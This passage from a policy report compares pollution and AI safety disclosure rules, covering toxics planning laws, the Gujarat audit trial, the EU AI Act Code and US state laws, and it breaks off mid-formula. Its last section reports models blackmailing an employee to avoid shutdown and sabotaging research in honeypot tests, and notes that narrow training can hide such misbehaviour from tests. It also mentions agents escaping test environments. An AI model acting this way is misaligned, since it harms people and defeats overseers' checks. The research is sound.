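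Performance rules can also go unrevised for decades. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits the concentration of various chemicals in workplace air. Most of its current limits date from 1971 and rest on even older science. In 1989 OSHA tried to update its limits for 428 substances at once. An appeals court rejected the whole rule in 1992 because the agency had not shown separately for each substance that the old limit left workers at significant risk. OSHA then went back to the old limits.

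The sulphur dioxide cap was also hard to update, because Congress had written the number into the statute and only Congress could change it. Later research showed that the pollution was more harmful than legislators had thought in 1990. In 2005 the EPA tried to tighten the system by making companies in eastern states surrender more allowances for each ton. A court ruled in 2008 that the agency had no power to do so, and the price of allowances collapsed.

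Tests can also become obsolete. The European emissions test that manufacturers exploited after 2007 took its final form in the 1990s, and its city-driving section dated from about 1970. Regulators kept using it after the industry had learned how to do well on it. Ossification made gaming easier in this case, so a rule can suffer from both failures at once.

Thomas McGarity, the law professor who did most to popularise the idea of ossification, blamed it on the rulemaking process. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) described how courts, Congress and the White House had each added requirements to that process. An American agency must publish a proposal, answer all significant comments, estimate costs and benefits, and get White House clearance for major rules. Opponents can then sue, and a judge may reject the rule because the agency did not explain one technical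 choice well enough. So officials write longer justifications or leave old rules unchanged. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that, over the previous three decades, OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard.

Companies that have already paid to comply may also defend an old rule, especially if it keeps competitors out. A legislature that distrusts an agency may write technical details into the statute, as Congress did with the sulphur dioxide cap. Changing those details then requires a new political majority.

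Not everyone agrees that the problem is general. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), analysed a large set of federal rules and found that agencies still issued many of them fairly quickly. Extra procedures did not clearly slow agencies down, except perhaps on proposals that had already been pending for a long time. But the data covered only rules that agencies had decided to propose, so it left out any updates that officials never attempted because they expected to lose in court. OSHA is probably an extreme case because it has to prove so much for each substance. An agency with a lighter burden of proof, or one whose rules nobody challenges, can keep them much more up to date.

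## Pollution reporting and planning laws: what mandatory description achieved

Some American pollution laws require companies to write reports or plans but don't limit emissions or require any equipment. The federal Toxics Release Inventory requires factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. Several states also require factories to study how they use those chemicals and write a plan for using less. Among older regulations, these laws are the closest precedent for AI disclosure, because a company can keep its methods as long as it describes them or their results.

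### One factory, two documents

Congress created the Inventory in 1986, two years after an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. A factory must report if it has at least ten employees and handles enough of a listed chemical in a year. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Toxics Release Inventory*, a critical account of the programme, gives the thresholds as 25,000 pounds for chemicals that a factory makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for those it uses in other ways. The EPA publishes the figures that factories report.

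Suppose a company uses 40,000 pounds of solvent a year to clean grease off metal parts, and 15,000 pounds evaporate. Its Inventory report would list the 15,000 pounds as a release to the air. This is a results disclosure. Neighbours could compare the figure with last year's or another factory's, but they would learn little about why the company needs so much solvent or whether something else would work.

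In Massachusetts, the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 also requires the company to study those questions. The Act created an institute, TURI, to support the programme. TURI's *Developing TUR Plans* lists what a plan must contain, including a diagram of the process, the purpose, quantity, cost and fate of each toxic chemical, and the options the company considered. The company must assess whether each option is technically feasible and what it would cost. In the solvent example, engineers would trace where all 40,000 pounds go and price alternatives, such as washing the parts with detergent or fitting a lid on the tank. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, and the company must update it every two years.

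The company keeps the full plan at the factory and sends the state a summary. State officials can ask to inspect the full plan, but the public cannot. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Trade secret protection* provisions, the company can also protect trade secrets in the documents it files by submitting one copy that conceals them and another in an envelope marked "Confidential". The public in Massachusetts therefore gets figures on toxic chemicals, but most of the description of methods is available only to the company and the regulator.

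### What the planning laws changed

Fourteen states adopted planning laws of this general kind in the 1990s, so researchers could compare them with the other states. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) made this comparison using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. Because the Inventory applied in every state, the comparison shows what the planning laws added to a duty to publish release figures.

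Plants under the planning laws reduced their releases by more than plants without such laws, and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report of the Harvard project that produced the study, gives the reduction as 30 per cent larger. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* puts the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds. This is a large effect for laws that, in Massachusetts at least, did not require anyone to carry out the plan.

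Coglianese and Nash's explanation is that a manager may suspect a cheaper and cleaner process exists but not think it worth an engineer's time to look for one. A planning law makes the company look, and the company will probably take any saving it finds. On this account, the law works only where there are savings to find, so a plant that could cut its releases only at great expense would write its plan without changing anything.

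The 30 per cent figure alone does not show how long the difference lasted. The effect might fade, because a company can make its cheapest changes only once. But some experts at a conference that Coglianese and Nash summarised expected the effect to grow. They thought information from planning takes time to reach the people who design products and processes, so the biggest changes might not come until the next product line.

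The states also chose whether to adopt these laws, and those that did may have had greener voters or stricter inspectors. Bennear adjusted for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, differences between plants and firms, and changes over time unrelated to the laws. These adjustments make the finding more credible, but they cannot remove unmeasured differences. The fourteen states also required companies to file public progress reports, and four required them to disclose how much of each chemical they used. The estimate therefore combines the effects of private planning and public reporting, and does not show how much each contributed.

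Even an imperfect comparison group is valuable here. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary EPA programme for metal finishers that began in 1998. Its roughly 300 members had made large improvements since 1992, but many of those improvements came before the programme existed.

More awkwardly, Bennear had to measure releases using the companies' own Inventory reports. A plant must report its releases of a chemical only if it uses enough of it, so a plant whose use drops just below the threshold can stop reporting those releases altogether. In an example from Stavins and Miller, a plant releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals in 1992. The next year it reports 495 pounds of one and nothing for the other, because its use of the second chemical has fallen below the threshold. Its reported total drops from 1,000 pounds to 495. If it still releases 500 pounds of the unreported chemical, the true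 total is 995. If that release fell by 5 per cent, the average rate, the true total is 970, so a real decline of 3 per cent looks like one of about 50 per cent.

Using Massachusetts data, the Harvard researchers estimated that up to 40 per cent of the state's reported decline might come from plants dropping below the thresholds. Plants in the other states faced the same federal thresholds, so it does not follow that 40 per cent of Bennear's effect was false. But if planning led more plants to drop just below them, Bennear's study would overstate how much pollution the laws prevented.

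### Whether the published figures were true

By the time Stavins and Miller wrote, reported releases of more than 300 chemicals had fallen by over 45 per cent since the Inventory began. Publication may have contributed, because companies dislike appearing on lists of the worst polluters, but the duty to report started everywhere at once, so it is hard to know what would have happened without it. In the chlorine industry, which Stavins and Miller could study more closely, plants that had to report were no more likely than others to adopt the cleanest technology, or to close if they used an older one. Chlorine plants are expensive to convert, so publication may have had more effect in other industries.

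The decline may also be partly an illusion, because many companies estimate their releases instead of measuring them. A National Academies committee examined one such method, which subtracts the amount of a chemical that leaves in the product from the amount the factory bought. If a factory buys a million pounds and ships 990,000 in its products, 10,000 pounds are unaccounted for. A 1 per cent error in the purchase records could double that figure or reduce it to zero.

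*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the measured concentrations did not always show similar drops.

They also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many collections of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected proportions:

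share of numbers that begin with digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In many sets of measurements, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and less than 5 per cent with 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. Where higher first digits were steadily less common in the monitor readings for a chemical, de Marchi and Hamilton expected a similar pattern in the companies' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not show one, and the researchers concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates.

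Neither test proves that anyone lied, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from factories too small to report, and rounding can distort first digits. But the tests are a good reason not to assume that a fall in reported releases means a fall in pollution.

Mistakes can also make a place look worse than it is. ProPublica sent reporters to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, which they had found in public data, and learned that it was not real. The alarming figures had been on the EPA's website, yet they had prompted no public outcry or enforcement. A company can therefore publish a shocking number without anyone reacting or noticing that it is wrong, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

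According to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, staff call some factories about their reports, including those with the largest releases or the biggest changes from the year before. These calls should catch many typing errors, but a company that reports a moderate, believable figure every year is much less likely to get a call.

Better checking can also make pollution appear to rise. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A company that fears an inspection may pollute less, but it may also admit how much it was already polluting. Researchers need their own measurements to separate these two effects.

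### The Gujarat audit trial

The best evidence on checking comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required outside audits of heavily polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, although the rules limited how many factories each team could audit, stopped a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

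Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, with 52,500 rupees per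 audit for the most accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

The researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to find out how false the ordinary audits were. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, including 73 per cent between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the rechecks, only 19 per cent were in that band and 59 per cent were over the limit. The auditors had apparently chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

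The researchers measured false reporting across all pollutants like this:

false compliance = share of readings within the limit according to auditors − share within the limit according to rechecks

Under the old system this was 29 percentage points, and the new system reduced it by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came mainly from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained. Auditors in the new system still put 39 per cent of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14 per cent in the rechecks.

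Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured their pollution at 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other group. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which gave those plants the most to fear from honest reports.

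The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. They had good reason to think those readings were genuine, though, because the same plants had long records of violations.

The trial also cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of it as a package. Reported pollution jumped when they began to pay for accuracy, so the bonus probably had its own effect, but this evidence rests on timing. The regulator had real power, and in the year before the trial it had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants that filed audits. Honest reports might have changed much less if factories had expected nobody to act on them.

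### Planning, publishing and checking

The planning laws seem to have worked mostly by making companies learn about their own factories. If so, a description of methods can reduce harm even when the public never sees it, provided the company does the study properly. Confidentiality may make a plan more candid, but it also removes outside pressure, and no study discussed here compares secret plans with published ones.

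Publication has a weaker record of changing behaviour, but it lets outsiders evaluate other rules, even when the published results are flawed. Bennear needed the Inventory's figures to test whether the planning laws worked. Published results become much more useful once somebody checks them.

The Gujarat trial is strong evidence for checking numbers, but it did not test checks on descriptions. Auditors also had to describe each plant's production process and pollution controls, and the rechecks covered only the measurements. A description of a method might be harder to verify, since an inspector can't take another sample. An inspector could still look for the equipment the company described, or ask to see its purchase records.

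Stavins and Miller, like Coglianese and Lazer, favour planning rules where results are hard to measure, but they add the condition that better planning must also lower risk. Coglianese and Crum recommend management-based rules for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*, but planning may not lower risk as readily in AI. A factory that studies its solvent use may find a way to buy less solvent, whereas an AI developer that studies its mitigations may find that a better one costs more and delays its model's release. The developer would then need a reason other than savings to act on its plan.

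## What AI laws now require developers to say about their mitigations

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that make AI developers report on how they handle the most serious risks. All four require developers to disclose something about the results of their risk assessments. Only the European rules clearly let a regulator find out how a developer built a mitigation, and the developer usually doesn't have to share the details until the regulator asks.

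### Europe's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation under Article 53. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. An annex lists what the documentation must contain, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and how the company obtained, cleaned and filtered its data.

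Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company must test the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also document its evaluations in detail and, where applicable, how it adapted the model through fine-tuning, a later stage of training that shapes the model's behaviour.

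This is method disclosure, but it covers mitigations only indirectly. The developer that trained its model to refuse requests for help making nerve agents should document the refusal training, because it is part of the training process. The documentation should also cover any dangerous papers the developer filtered out of its data. But the annex does not require a separate account of each mitigation, so the developer could describe its training in general terms and barely mention the refusals.

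The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains more detailed requirements, including ten commitments on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, which published the final version in July 2025.

The Code is voluntary, as its drafters stress in a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text. A company can decline to sign, as Meta said in July 2025 it would, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code is therefore a means of compliance, much like DO-178 in aviation.

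The drafters expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and they urged the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Without such reviews, the Code could become outdated, as the rules on workplace chemicals did.

### What a mitigation has to achieve

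Measure 5.1 of the Code requires "appropriate" safety mitigations that are robust enough against people who try to defeat them. It mentions jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model answers when it should refuse, and fine-tuning attacks, in which somebody trains the model further to remove its refusals.

How robust a mitigation must be depends partly on how the company releases the model. Refusal training might be enough for a model people can use only through the company's service, but not for one they can download, because they could fine-tune their copy without the company noticing.

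Measure 5.1 of the Code lists examples of mitigations, such as filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users at first. None of these is compulsory, and the Code sets no pass mark, such as refusing 99 per cent of requests for help with a weapon. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must keep the risk within them, so the measure is largely management-based. Its requirement that mitigations be robust works like a loosely worded performance standard, and companies and officials may disagree about whether a mitigation meets it.

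The Code is more specific about security mitigations, which protect the model from theft and leaks. A company must plan for attackers including insiders and non-governmental outside groups. The glossary describes such a group as comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million for the attack.

Measure 6.2 then refers to an appendix of specific security measures. For example, companies must check at least every six months who has access to an unreleased model's parameters (the numbers set during training). They must also run background checks on staff who could read or change them. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

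The appendix makes such substitutions easier to judge than DO-178B did, because it gives the objective of each measure. This is close to what Rushby recommended for aviation software. For example, one objective is to prevent people from copying parameters to unmanaged devices, and the measure is access controls that send an alert when somebody tries. A company that departs from the list must explain in its report how its alternative achieves the objective, which gives officials something definite to check. Officials have no comparable list for safety mitigations.

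### What goes into the Model Report

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.1 requires a high-level account of how the company developed the model, including its training method and data. This account discloses methods, but it concerns the model as a whole, and the company can keep it short because it only has to be "high-level".

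Measure 7.1 requires more detail about how the developer wants the model to behave. The report must list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and it must include the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. If a developer relies on the system prompt to make its model refuse, the AI Office receives the mitigation itself as well as a description of it.

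Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. The developer must also identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. These requirements resemble a safety case, and a bare statement that the risks are acceptable would not satisfy them. If the developer in the nerve-agent example argued that the risk was acceptable because the model refuses, one condition to identify might be the publication of a reliable jailbreak.

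Measure 7.3 covers the evidence and is most precise about test results. The company must report every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring and the techniques it used to draw out the model's full abilities. It must also compare the risks the model poses with mitigations in place to the risks it poses at its full abilities. Another part of the Code requires the evaluations to check how well mitigations work, including under attack.

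The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples make it harder for a company to show only flattering examples, but five samples can miss rare failures. If a model gave dangerous answers to 2 per cent of the requests in a test, five random samples would contain no dangerous answer about 90 per cent of the time.

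Measure 7.3 requires "a description" of all safety mitigations, how they meet Measure 5.1, and their limitations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour harder to spot later. A company could hardly report this without disclosing that it had trained on such examples, so an honest account of limitations will sometimes include part of the method.

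### How much "a description" leaves open

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" and "state of the art" but not "description". The developer in the nerve-agent example could describe its refusal training in at least three ways (the figures are invented):

- We trained the model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons.
- After the main training, we fine-tuned the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and checked that it still answered ordinary chemistry questions.
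- We fine-tuned the model on 40,000 requests. Chemists wrote 3,000 of them and another AI model wrote the rest. A third model graded the answers, and chemists rechecked one in fifty. We removed any request that also appeared in our safety tests.

All of these are descriptions in the ordinary sense. The single sentence names the mitigation but otherwise adds little to a bare statement. The version with figures is a full method disclosure, and an official could follow up by asking, for instance, how often the chemists disagreed with the grader.

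Other parts of the Code narrow the choice a little. Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep "a detailed description" of their safety mitigations in separate records, so the plain "description" in the Model Report presumably means something less. But signatories also agree to keep the level of detail proportionate to the risk and to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, so a company whose model could help someone make nerve agents would struggle to defend a one-sentence description. Still, the Code does not specifically require companies to report where the training examples came from or who graded the answers.

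### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Companies must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they release the model. They may redact only what national security law requires. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but it must first send an interim version that includes its justification for the release. Companies can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to accept the report, whereas offshore operators must wait for HSE to accept their safety case.

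The company must keep the detailed description of its mitigations for at least ten years after it puts the model on the market, and it provides the description only if the AI Office asks. This is the Code's strongest requirement for method disclosure, but its value depends on officials noticing something in the ordinary report that leads them to ask for more.

The public gets much less information. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations. Companies may remove anything that would weaken a mitigation or reveal sensitive commercial information.

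Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a precise account of how a filter recognises weapons requests would help people evade it. There is less reason to withhold the number of chemists who checked the training data. The arrangement resembles the Massachusetts planning law, but the AI Office is better placed than Massachusetts officials because it receives a substantial report without having to ask.

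The Code also addresses outdated descriptions, which contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. A company must update its Model Report if it has reason to think that its justification for releasing the model no longer holds, for example because it has trained the model further. If it changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must normally send an updated report at least every six months. Each update must list what changed and why.

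If a model is involved in a serious incident, the company must investigate the cause and tell the AI Office about any mitigation that failed or someone bypassed. It must report a death within ten days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. It can submit the full analysis up to 60 days after resolving the incident.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws share much of their wording. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They focus on catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks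 without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects (*California SB 53*, 2025, AGORA's copy). These include applying mitigations, reviewing before release whether they are adequate, and using third parties to assess how well they work. A developer could comply by explaining that it adds safeguards whenever a model passes a certain capability threshold, without explaining how it makes those safeguards.

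With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of any outside evaluators, and "other steps taken" to follow the framework. The law therefore requires developers to disclose results, but in much less detail than Europe does. The results concern the risk from the model, so the law does not expressly require a score for each mitigation. It also requires nothing like Europe's random samples. A developer could cover the "other steps" with a bare statement that it had put appropriate safeguards in place.

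SB 53 does not require developers to say how they made a mitigation. A separate California law comes closer, as CalMatters notes in its summary of the bill. That law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. A developer that had filtered out papers on nerve agents would have to mention the filtering, but a brief summary would be enough.

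Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. SB 53 does not give any regulator routine access to the original.

The law gives even a bare statement some legal force, because developers may not make materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer must also comply with its own framework. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. These rules make a developer's promises enforceable, but they also give the developer a reason to promise little.

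Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

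Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the framework duties in the two states identical, but the wording differs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects. Officials could use those words to reject a vague framework. But the words apply to the developer's procedures, so New York does not currently require anyone to explain how they made a particular mitigation.

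That could change without a new statute. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office might use this power to require developers to disclose their methods, though a developer could argue in court that such a rule went beyond implementing the act. The act also requires a "disclosure statement", but this covers the developer's identity, offices, owners and contacts. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

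Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027 and the framework and audit duties a year later.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which may differ in places from the law as later signed, copies California's list of ten subjects. It also does not require developers to describe how they made a mitigation. It does require them to provide summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, to make claims about the models easier to verify.

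The engrossed bill requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the disclosure duties, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. Because the developer has to follow its own framework, the auditor should find out whether promised mitigations exist, but the bill does not require the auditor to test how well they work. The auditor may see the unredacted documents, though the developer can limit access to its own premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The public and the state get a redacted version of the audit report.

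The bill bars financial ties between the developer and its auditor, apart from the auditor's fee, which may not depend on the result. These protections are sensible, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial. The bill does not adopt the trial's main reforms, such as assigning auditors at random and rechecking their work, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year may still have a reason to be lenient.

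### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as part of a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

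The Accord had no deadlines until the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Reuters gave 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum standards on internal controls. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies set January dates for board reviews.

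There is no penalty for missing these dates, and a voluntary agreement cannot oblige a company to say how it made a mitigation. The Accord most resembles a management-based rule, but it has no legal force. It also raises the question of who audits the auditors, which Desai (2026) discusses in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and so has an interest in the answer, but the Gujarat trial suggests the question matters.

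### Who can enforce these duties

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than the American states can impose for a single violation. The Commission can also fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers to its formal requests for information.

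The Commission may soon open its first formal investigations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such testing. Signatories of the Code commit to managing risks during development as well as after release, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

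The Commission also needs enough experts to challenge the Model Reports it receives, as HSE's specialists challenge offshore safety cases. In 2025 the Code's drafters praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few. They recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act.

In the United States, enforcement depends mainly on state attorneys general. SB 53 does not require any agency to review the published frameworks, so someone has to notice a problem and report it to the attorney general. The law protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report violations, and the Illinois bill has similar protections. In Illinois, too, only the attorney general can sue for violations, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*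 (2026).

The table compares the regimes as they stood in early December 2026. The Illinois entries on content, confidentiality and checking follow the engrossed bill.

| Regime | Content required on mitigations | Recipient | Confidentiality | Checking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Method: training process, design choices and data filtering. Results: evaluations. | AI Office, on request | Officials must protect confidential information | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
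| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Results in detail; "a description" of all safety mitigations; fuller method on request | AI Office; summary for the public where necessary | Almost no redactions for the AI Office; wide removals for the public | AI Office reads reports; outside evaluators test most new models | None of its own; the Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act |
| California SB 53 | Procedures for applying mitigations; summary of risk results; no duty to give method | Public | Developer may redact and must give reasons | No routine review of frameworks | Up to $1 million per violation |
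| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, but procedures "in detail"; the new office may add reporting duties | Public | As in California | New state office administers the act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | As in California, plus an audit report | Public; redacted audit report also goes to the state | As in California, but the auditor sees unredacted documents | Yearly audit by a firm the developer chooses | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
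| White House Accord (voluntary) | No binding duty; commitments on controls, audits and board oversight | No legally required recipient | No statutory rules | Outside auditors, due by 31 December 2026 | None |

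## Why the way a mitigation was built changes what its test results mean

A rule that asks AI developers only for test results assumes that two models with the same score on a safety test are about equally safe. Lawmakers could reasonably choose such a rule, since results are easier to compare than descriptions and publishing them gives away fewer trade secrets. The EPA doesn't need to know how a factory cut its emissions if it can measure what comes out of the chimney, and the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses looks like the same kind of measurement. But experiments at Anthropic and Google show how models with the same score can differ in safety.

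### Two routes to the same score

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional test scenarios. In one, a model had access to company emails showing that the model would soon be shut down and that the employee responsible was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him. Researchers call this kind of test a honeypot because it gives a model a chance to misbehave and records whether it does.

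*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for a remedy. Many of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved an average of 22 per cent of the time across three honeypots. The honeypots tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained the model on cases very similar to the test. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted. Even so, the rate fell only to 15 per cent.

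The researchers lowered the rate further by improving the answers in the transcripts. They gave the AI extra instructions to be honest, respect rules and leave final decisions to people while it wrote the answers, then deleted those instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss why the misdeed would be wrong, whereas the earlier ones had often ignored the opportunity for it. Training on the new answers cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1 per cent.

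The researchers also tried training data that looked much less like the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma. They could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and they ask the AI for advice. The AI takes no action itself and gives a careful answer that fits Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. This training data worked as well as the largest set of test-like cases, though it was only a small fraction of the size. The table measures data in tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes.

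| Additional training of Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Test-like cases in which the AI resists | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like cases with better reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

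Anthropic also used a broader automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on these separate measures. The model trained to give advice did best of those they compared, even though it and the model trained on test-like cases both scored about 1 per cent on the honeypots.

Suppose each version had come from a different company, and each company had reported only that it cut harmful behaviour from 22 per cent to 1 per cent. A regulator would have concluded that both had nearly solved the problem. Both reports would have been accurate, but the conclusion would have been wrong for the model trained on test-like cases. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

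Anthropic had already trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on cases resembling the test. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the honeypot, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, which changed the training of a single model. The experiments are also limited because Anthropic built the models, the honeypots and the audit, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies' models might respond differently.

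### How much a pass is worth

A little probability shows why the training matters. Let s be the share of models that are safe, p the chance that a safe model passes the test, and q the chance that an unsafe one does. Then:

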